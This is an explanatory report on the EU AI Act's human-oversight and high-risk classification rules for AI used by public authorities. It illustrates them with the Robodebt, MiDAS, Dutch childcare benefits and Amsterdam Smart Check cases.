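# Human Oversight of High-Risk AI Decisions in Government and the Ban on Manipulative AI

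## What do the new laws ask of governments that use AI to decide about people?

Public authorities in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, whom the tax office audits, whom the police investigate and who may enter the country. The people affected usually cannot go to another provider, and a wrong decision can take away their income or their right to stay. The European Commission warns in its overview *AI Act* that often nobody can find out why an AI system produced a result, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit was treated unfairly.

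The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, a regulation that directly binds companies and authorities in every member state of the European Union (EU). It requires human oversight of AI systems used for purposes that lawmakers consider high-risk, which means people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use. This protects the judgment of officials who make decisions about other people. The Act also protects people's judgment about their own affairs by forbidding AI that manipulates them into decisions that do them serious harm.

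### A benefits office and its fraud score

A benefits office might use software to score every application for signs of fraud. Applications above a certain score would go to a case handler, an official who could pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more documents.

The score is decision support, meaning an output that an official uses when deciding. If the office instead let the software refuse every application above the threshold, it would be making automated decisions, which are decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether a government "lets AI decide", because the software could be identical in both cases and only the office's procedure differs.

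The line between automated and human decisions is less clear than it looks. A handler who has a few minutes per file and confirms every flag takes part in the procedure but may not really be deciding anything, and the word "meaningful" is meant to address such cases. If the office pays applications below the threshold without anyone reading them, those are automated decisions too, though welcome ones, and they may well be the majority. Outsiders can also mistake human decisions for automated ones. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, mention Australia's visa cancellations, where some people believe that a machine orders deportations although officials still hold the discretion.

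The AI Act covers tools described as "decision support", because its definition of an AI system includes software that generates predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. The fraud score is therefore covered even though a person signs every refusal. French administrative law also applies to such tools. As Kastanas and Pavlidis explain, an authority must tell people how an algorithm contributed to a decision, even if the algorithm didn't make the decision alone. EU data protection law, by contrast, gives special rights to people who face *solely* automated decisions, so what a claimant can demand depends on whether there is a real human decision-maker. The AI Act leaves those rights in place.

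Some scoring tools fall outside the AI Act because its definition of an AI system depends on whether the software infers how to produce its output. In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before a regulation's articles and explain it, the European Parliament and Council exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A model that learned from past fraud cases which applications look suspicious is an AI system, but a points table that officials drew up by hand (ten points for a missing payslip, five for a recent change of address) is not, even if a computer adds up the points and a mistake harms the claimant just as much.

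### Who is responsible for what

The Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Both definitions expressly include public authorities, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text.

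If the benefits office buys a finished product that a software company sells under its own brand, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office's own data team builds the system, the office is both. The office is also both, and carries the provider's duties, if it hires a contractor to build the system and then runs it under the office's name. This is because the definition of a provider includes a body that *has* a system developed, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

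This matters for oversight because the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must give that job to people with the competence and authority to do it. The provider also sets the system's "intended purpose", the use it is meant for, and the high-risk classification depends heavily on that purpose. An office that fills both roles cannot blame a vendor. Kastanas and Pavlidis warn that when the roles are separate, the provider controls the design and logic while the authority makes the decision, so a person who is wrongly refused may struggle to establish which of them is accountable.

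The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does cover ordinary policing and border control.

### Human-centricity, a principle with little force of its own

The oversight rule is based on the idea, which EU institutions call human-centricity, that AI should serve people and respect their dignity, autonomy and rights. In a communication of 8 April 2019, the European Commission traced to its 2018 AI strategy and coordinated plan the view that AI is "not an end in itself" and exists to serve people. The idea became an established part of EU policy with the ethics guidelines presented the same day by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Commission. The group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which was "human agency and oversight" (European Commission web page,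 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). Five years later, the European Parliament and Council expressed a similar idea in recital 6 of the AI Act, writing that AI "should serve as a tool for people".

The guidelines describe three forms of oversight, and they differ a great deal in what they would mean for a claimant:

- With a human *in the loop*, the case handler takes part in each decision.
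- With a human *on the loop*, the system could refuse claims by itself while an official monitors it.
- With a human *in command*, managers decide whether and how to use the system at all, perhaps after looking at total refusals, and need not see any individual case.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, published by the legal publication In Principle, points out that the last two allow full automation of the process. An authority could therefore call its system "human-centric", in the language of the 2019 guidelines, and still refuse benefits automatically.

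Critics also question how people can supervise a system that outperforms them at a task. In Principle defends the lawmakers by arguing that only people can understand the wider context in which a system operates and recognise the risks it creates, however capable it is in a narrow area. On this view, giving humans the last word is partly a choice of values, which no benchmark result could refute. But experiments with human reviewers can test whether people notice what the system misses.

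The principle does appear in a binding article. Article 1 lists the purposes of the AI Act: to improve the EU's internal market, to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard, and to support innovation. Several of these aims can conflict, and the article does not require a benefits office to do anything. The remaining mentions are in the recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves. In recital 27, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lawmakers call the expert group's seven principles "non-binding".

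An enforceable duty needs more than a principle. It needs somebody who must act, something they must do, and an authority that can penalise them if they don't. The oversight provisions, Article 14 for providers and Article 26 for deployers, are meant to supply this. The principle is still useful, because the drafting has a gap. Read literally, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't plainly require them to make sure that a person oversees the system. One could argue that an office which never sets up any oversight has nothing to assign, and so breaks no rule.

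*In Principle* rejects that reading. The recitals present oversight as necessary to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures, so they have to apply those measures. This seems the better reading, because it would be odd to make providers build controls that every deployer was free to ignore. But the argument relies on purpose and context, and a claimant's case would be easier to argue if the law contained an explicit sentence.

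### Where the two rules sit in the Act

The European Commission describes the AI Act as sorting AI into four levels of risk. The Act prohibits practices at the top level outright. The Commission counts nine of them and lists harmful manipulation and deception first. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful if providers and deployers meet a set of requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including public benefits, policing, migration and justice. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on the remaining systems, which make up most AI.

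Human oversight is one of several requirements for using high-risk AI. A benefits office may score applicants for fraud if it meets all of them. Meeting them does not make a prohibited manipulative practice lawful, however closely people supervise it. The ban is unlikely to apply to a fraud score that claimants never interact with. It is more likely to apply to a chatbot that the same office puts on its website to talk to claimants.

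### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed several of the dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the original bans, including the ban on manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, but not the high-risk duties |
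| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that produces sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as public benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

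So the benefits office must already comply with the ban on manipulation, but its duty to oversee its fraud score has not yet taken effect. Data protection law and national administrative law apply in the meantime.

The main reason for the delay was missing standards. A harmonised standard is a technical document that translates a legal requirement into specifications, and a provider that follows one is presumed to have complied with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set of standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on providers' quality management, came out only in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard that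 specifies adequate human oversight. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also attribute the delay to member states being late in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

According to the regulation's own footnotes, Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the regulation is the better authority. It was published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new rules entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original high-risk duties would have begun.

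### Systems that authorities already use

Many offices will have bought their systems before December 2027. Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote, covers these purchases. The high-risk duties generally apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the duties start to apply. A bank could in principle run an old credit-scoring system for decades without coming under them. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

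Suppose the benefits office has used its fraud score since 2023. If it leaves the design alone, it has until August 2030 to meet the oversight requirements. If it has the model substantially redesigned in 2028, the requirements apply from then. If it replaces the old system in 2028 with a newly developed one, there is no grace period.

The exemption covers more than systems already in use. In recital 39 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that it applies to the type and model of a system. Once a vendor has lawfully sold a single unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. A second benefits office could install the same product for the first time in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. This gives vendors an incentive to get their products onto the market before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, even though the software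 may need correcting.

Existing public-sector systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the amended article and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An answer on the European Commission's help desk gives 31 December 2030 instead. That is the deadline in Article 111(1), which covers AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems for borders, visas and asylum. The help desk seems to have confused the two deadlines, and an office that relied on its answer would be almost five months late.

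None of these grace periods covers the prohibited practices. Article 111(2) expressly leaves the bans untouched, so an authority cannot defend using a manipulative system by saying it bought the system years ago.

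## What went wrong when agencies automated decisions about people?

The best-documented failures happened before any of the AI Act's oversight duties applied. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system, agencies used software to notify people that they owed money or had committed fraud, without an official reviewing the case first. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials checked flagged applications by hand, but many parents were still financially ruined. Amsterdam later built a welfare model called Smart Check with most of the safeguards that experts recommend, but abandoned it after testing it on real applicants.

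### Robodebt: a correct total and a false debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated process to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Justice Murphy describes the method in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The software took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, which is called income averaging. It then compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming. If the average was higher, the software inferred an overpayment.

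But Australian benefits depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. For example, a casual worker might be on a café's books for a whole year. She works full time for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims nothing. Then the café has no shifts for her for 13 fortnights, and she claims a benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full A$600 each fortnight. The tax office correctly records her income for the year as A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

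| Each fortnight on benefit | Income | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$600 | A$600 | A$0 |
| What averaging implies | A$1,000 | A$200 | A$600 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,200, but she owes nothing. Her own reports and the tax office's total are both right, so she won't find a mistake by checking either.

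Income averaging gives the right answer for people on a steady wage. It works badly for people with irregular hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by a researcher who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, explains the problem.

When the software found a mismatch, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income. If they didn't answer, or couldn't find enough payslips and bank statements, it treated the averaged figures as true and sent another letter stating the debt. Some of the periods were years in the past, and people often struggled to get the documents. By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful* in LSJ, an Australian legal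 magazine.

In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A conventional error rate would be misleading, because the government had no legal basis for any debt that relied on averaging alone. Some of these people had been overpaid, however. When officials recalculated the debts from other evidence, some were at least as large as the amount already collected.

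In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year avoided the word "averaging" and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Justice Beach quotes this history in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). By May 2017, the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed its method nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question. The government conceded in a test case in November 2019.

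The government then promised to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. Justice Murphy saw little evidence then that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely. But a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, uncovered thousands of internal documents, which led to a new claim that certain officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled that claim without a trial for up to A$548.5 million more, and Justice Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

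The settlement includes A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. People who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss, or apply for an individual assessment. The last assessed payments should arrive by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

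### MiDAS: fraud findings without an official

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the claims software at Michigan's unemployment agency, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS made the finding of fraud itself, whereas a fraud score would only have flagged a case for a handler to consider. When settling the resulting lawsuit, the Michigan Attorney General acknowledged that the state had taken paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process from people it had falsely accused.

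When the state reviewed some of the cases, it found that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). That figure is the share of reviewed accusations that were false, so it doesn't measure how well MiDAS handled the claims it let through. The state auditor had already found something similar. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, so this figure probably exaggerates the error rate. Counts of the victims also vary, from the 20,000 in that headline to the 40,000 that journalists reported later.

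Many people couldn't appeal in time. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency failed to notify the accused properly, so the deadline could pass before they knew of the accusation.

A human check would probably have made a large difference here. The reviewers who later opened the files could tell that most of the findings were wrong, and much of the evidence they relied on was presumably available before the state took anyone's wages, although claimants may have supplied new documents in the meantime. The error rate was 93%, so a handler who looked at even a small sample of files each month should have noticed the problem.

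Redress came slowly. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state contested the case up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that they could claim money from the state. The state then settled for $20 million, although Michigan Public (2022) notes that not everyone it had wrongly accused would be eligible. The claimants waited nearly nine years for the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

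### The Dutch scandal: officials who looked

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it checked more applications before paying, and used a risk-classification model to choose which ones. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, describes a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. Staff checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents.

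On paper, this is the same arrangement as in the benefits office with its fraud score. Most of the harm came from what staff did after they found a fault. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a parent who had failed to pay part of their own contribution could lose the whole allowance and have to repay everything. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to repay the full debt in 24 monthly instalments. If the parent couldn't, the state could seize the family's car or force the sale of their home.

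So a conscientious official who correctly spotted a small mistake in a file could still set off a ruinous outcome. The law gave that official almost no room to be lenient. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an administration making so many payments had to operate like a machine. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The committee thought the courts had for years helped to apply the legislation more ruthlessly than its text required.

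Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, but the parliamentary committee's findings support a weaker claim. In the case that brought the affair to public attention, a special anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare provider, before anyone had investigated the parents individually. Officials chose those groups and knowingly took the risk of pursuing law-abiding families. The committee's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, so its report doesn't establish how many victims the model selected. The scandal is good evidence about discriminatory scoring and harsh rules, but poor evidence about fully automated decisions, because people were involved in most of the decisions.

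The national ombudsman exposed the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the responsible minister at first thought it was an isolated case. Later estimates of the number affected range from at least 10,000 people to nearly 35,000 parents. The committee concluded that the accusations against parents were mostly wrong, though it gave no error rate. According to DutchNews (2021), the government resigned in January 2021, after pledging at least €30,000 to each family. Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that one couple who had testified to a later inquiry were still fighting to bring their children home from foster care.

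### Smart Check: safeguards and a second failure

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who wanted the project stopped. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail.

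The plan for human oversight was also more careful than in the other cases. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and someone in a different department would make the decision. Staff received instructions and training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

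The journalists of Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* audited the model with the city's help. Their figures for the original version are worth working through:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

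The bottom row is roughly the product of the two above it. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a groundless investigation because the model flagged so many more of them, even though any single flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. A case handler, who sees only the flagged files, would wrongly conclude that the model was harder on Dutch people, however carefully they read each file. To correct that impression, someone has to count the outcomes for all applicants, including those the model never flagged.

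The city did count, and it tried to remove the bias by giving some past cases more weight than others in the training data. That largely worked in testing. Then in 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved closer review.

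The training data caused part of the problem. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of them had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggest that the threshold was therefore too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. They found the reversed bias harder to explain.

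In November 2023 the responsible city official stopped the pilot. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Some applicants had presumably gone through a needless investigation, which could mean handing over bank statements or receiving a home visit, and a fair final decision doesn't undo that. But the city found the fault itself within months, before making the system permanent. The welfare office let caseworkers choose whom to investigate again, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was dissatisfied because he saw returning to a biased manual process as a decision too.

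### What a reviewer could have changed

A person who checked each case would have helped most in Michigan. In Australia it would have depended on the instructions. An official told to average the tax data whenever a recipient failed to send payslips would have arrived at the same A$5,200 with a pocket calculator. (Since people wrote that rule in full, the averaging would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system too.)

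The Royal Commission nevertheless called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That seems right, because automation turned averaging from an occasional fallback into the standard method. Before Robodebt, officials had used it "relatively seldom", and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ's report on the commission's findings.

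The Australian and Michigan schemes also made it hard for people to respond. Australia put the burden of proof on recipients, who had to document their earnings from years before, and Michigan gave people inadequate notice. When a person hasn't replied, a reviewer has little to go on except the machine's result. Reviewers need to be able to contact the claimant or employer, and to drop the case if the evidence is still weak.

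Financial pressure probably also discouraged officials from correcting errors. The Australian government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Dutch tax administration received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by cutting the number of benefits awarded incorrectly. Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. An official who cleared a large share of the flagged cases would have reduced the savings that justified the programme, though none of this proves that anyone ignored errors for the sake of the budget.

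The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called for a clear way to have decisions reviewed, plain-language explanations, published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit automated systems. It also called for managers to consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, and to respond when those staff report a problem. None of its 57 recommendations would require an official to check every automated decision.

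## How does EU law identify a high-risk government system?

For software that helps officials decide about people, the answer depends on five questions, which the provider takes in order:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Does that purpose appear in Annex III?
4. If so, does the filter mechanism in Article 6(3) exempt it?
5. Does it profile people? If it does, the filter is unavailable and the system stays high-risk.

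The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give the fullest explanation of these steps. They sort many example systems into those that are high-risk, those outside Annex III and those the filter exempts. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects regulators to start from them, so a provider that disagrees will need to record its reasons.

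The Commission extended the consultation on the draft by a month, to 23 July 2026. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It does not seem to have done so as of early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no adoption among developments up to 24 November. The Commission's rulings could therefore still change.

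### What the software is, and what it is for

Under EU law, a system counts as AI only if it infers how to produce its output. This includes a fraud-scoring model that learned from past cases but excludes a hand-written points table.

The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

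If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as intended, especially when the system could feasibly perform them. A vendor of a general-purpose tool therefore can't avoid high-risk classification by selling an assistant "for all office tasks" and never mentioning benefit decisions. Forbidding those decisions in the terms of service isn't enough either if the sales brochure promotes them.

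If the vendor really has excluded such uses and the benefits office still uses the assistant to screen claims, the office changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under Article 25, the office then becomes the system's provider, with the provider's duties. The original vendor would normally have to cooperate by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes. But in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union released vendors from this obligation if they clearly stated that nobody should turn their system into a high-risk one. The office would then have no right to the documents it needs to fulfil its duties as provider.

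### The uses in Annex III that concern public authorities

Annex III lists specific uses within eight areas. A system isn't high-risk merely because a school or a police force uses it.

| Area | Listed uses that public authorities may have |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
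| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the right level of education, detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruiting and managing staff |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for public benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; prioritising emergency calls and patients; assessing creditworthiness, for example for public loans |
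| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone will become a victim, offend or reoffend; lie detectors; evaluating the reliability of evidence; profiling people during criminal investigations |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors; assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, except by checking travel documents |
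| Justice and democracy | Assisting judicial authorities or alternative dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

Being listed in Annex III doesn't make a use lawful. For biometrics, policing and migration, the annex covers systems only "in so far as" other EU or national law permits them. A border lie detector could therefore match a description in the annex and still be illegal.

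Point 5(a) of the annex is the relevant one for the benefits office. It covers benefits and services that people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. The European Commission reads this to include healthcare, pensions, unemployment and family benefits, housing support and childcare. A system is high-risk even if it only assesses eligibility and leaves the award to someone else. A system that only grants benefits is also high-risk, because the office may later reclaim money it awarded by mistake.

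Under this reading, the risk model in the Dutch childcare scandal would be high-risk, even though a tax administration ran it, because parents were applying for a benefit.

Three of the Commission's rulings apply across all eight areas.

Adding a human, such as an official who signs the decisions, does not change a system's class. The system's intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III. The European Commission points out that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If promising oversight took a system out of the class, the provider would no longer have to provide it.

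Annex III covers contractors because it refers to use by public authorities "or on their behalf". A private company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases. A firm that scores claims for the benefits office is thus treated the same as the office's own staff. An accounting firm that is legally required to look for money laundering acts on its own behalf when it does so, even if the police later benefit.

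**Linked components count as one system.** An office might buy one tool that reads documents, another that compares them with tax records, and a third that recommends an outcome. If their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as a single high-risk system, even if some would be exempt on their own. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate linked actions. A component can keep its exemption if it is separable from the rest and doesn't contribute to the examination of individual cases.

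The third ruling will probably matter more as authorities adopt AI agents. Without it, a vendor could describe an agent that processes a claim from start to finish as a series of small, harmless administrative tasks.

### Four conditions for an exemption

Lawmakers included the filter mechanism because some tools that fall within a listed use have hardly any effect on decisions. A provider needs to meet only one of four conditions and doesn't have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets all four in light of the filter's underlying requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

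- **A narrow procedural task.** An immigration office could use AI to scan visa files, convert them to text, sort the pages into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. The tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled them "useful" or "less useful", or suggested whether the applicant was credible.
- **Improving completed human work.** A manager decides on a promotion and writes the reasons, and an AI system then makes the text clearer and flags wording that may be biased. It may refine the result but mustn't change anyone's rights or economic position. A tool that proposes a substantially different solution has gone beyond improving.
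- **Detecting decision patterns.** A benefits office could analyse past eligibility checks to find officials' decisions that deviate from earlier practice. The system may explain the discrepancy, but it can't propose a new outcome, and a person must reconsider the whole case before changing anything.
- **A preparatory task.** A tool could give a case handler the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and the office's internal guidelines, without analysing the applicant's case. General information is preparatory. A specific recommendation isn't, even if the official is free to ignore it.

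The third condition allows more than the others because a pattern detector's output may lead an official to reverse a decision, while a tool that improves completed work must leave the decision unchanged. As a safeguard, the comparison comes after a full human assessment, so at least one person has already considered the case without the system's output.

### When a system profiles people

A provider whose system performs profiling cannot rely on any of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the European Commission divides it into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

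AI systems always meet the first element of profiling, so disputes will usually be about the third, which is whether the system evaluates a person. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because a system can do it without predicting or judging anything about them. The Commission also gives the example of customs software that uses the routing, container number and payment method to estimate whether a consignment breaks import rules. This isn't profiling, because the software evaluates goods rather than a person.

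Profiling staff, not just applicants, can keep a system in the high-risk class. Another of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for inconsistencies in recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It could have qualified as a pattern detector if it had not profiled the recruiters. The benefits office should therefore be careful about also using a quality-control tool to appraise its case handlers.

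This exception alone probably decides most cases involving tools that score applicants, because a fraud or eligibility score that uses personal data is very likely to evaluate someone's reliability or economic situation.

### The benefits office's tools

The draft contains examples close to nearly everything that the benefits office might buy:

| Tool | Result | The Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|
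| Flags applications with possible signs of fraud | High-risk | The flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers legal questions about an applicant's case | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Retrieves facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It doesn't evaluate the facts, and the handler must review them |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | It only summarises, and the handler must review the reports |
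| Translates applications | Exempt | Translation is unavoidable but doesn't decide eligibility |
| Sends each application to the right official | Outside Annex III | It doesn't assess eligibility |

In the first example, the system flags a claim, and a case handler then "takes over" and assesses whether it is fraudulent. The European Commission still considers the system high-risk. This is right, because some of the harm occurs before the handler acts. A flagged applicant may wait weeks longer for money and have to produce documents that others don't.

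The score wouldn't qualify for the filter either. Assigning a score goes beyond a narrow procedural task, a specific evaluation of a case isn't a preparatory task, and estimating whether someone is likely to be dishonest is profiling. By the same reasoning, Amsterdam's Smart Check would be high-risk, even though separate employees handle screening, investigation and decisions.

Point 5(b), on creditworthiness, has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, which the Commission applies where fraud detection is the main intended use. Point 5(a), on public benefits, has no such exception. A tool that looks for forged payslips could therefore be high-risk when a benefits office uses it to check claims, but not when a bank uses it to check loan applications. A person refused unemployment benefit usually can't apply elsewhere, which may justify the difference, though a person rejected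 by every bank isn't much better off.

The two chatbots are harder to separate than they appear in the table. "How old is the applicant?" is a question of fact, and "Does she meet the residence condition?" asks for a legal assessment. But a handler might also ask how many months the applicant has lived in the country. If her lease, registration and employer's records disagree, the chatbot has to choose which record to use, and the number it gives may decide the claim.

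The same chatbot can usually answer all three questions. Under the Commission's approach to intended purpose, a provider that wants the exemption would have to limit the product's intended purpose to retrieving facts and say so clearly in all its materials. Otherwise the system is high-risk, even if it can also look up facts such as birthdays.

### Does a human check exempt some tools after all?

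The exemptions for retrieving facts and summarising reports both mention that the case handler must review the information. That looks inconsistent with the ruling that human involvement doesn't change a system's risk class.

The European Commission says that human involvement can't exempt a system by itself, but can help to show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory. On this view, the exemption depends on the task, and the human role is evidence of what the task is. This works for the chatbot that retrieves an applicant's age, because reading a date of birth from a form is a narrow task whether or not anyone double-checks it.

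The case for exemption is weaker for medical summaries, because the system selects which details to leave out. If a claimant's twelve-page report mentions on page nine that she can't sit for more than half an hour, and the summary omits this, a handler who relies on the summary may refuse a claim that the full report supports. The Commission denies the exemption to tools that hide documents or label them "less useful", and omitting a detail from a summary has much the same effect.

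The summary is harmless because the handler must also review the relevant information in the original reports. The exemption therefore depends mostly on the human check, despite the Commission's general rule. The same is true of another of the Commission's examples, a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations with applicants. It is exempt "in so far as" the handler was present and is able to check the summary.

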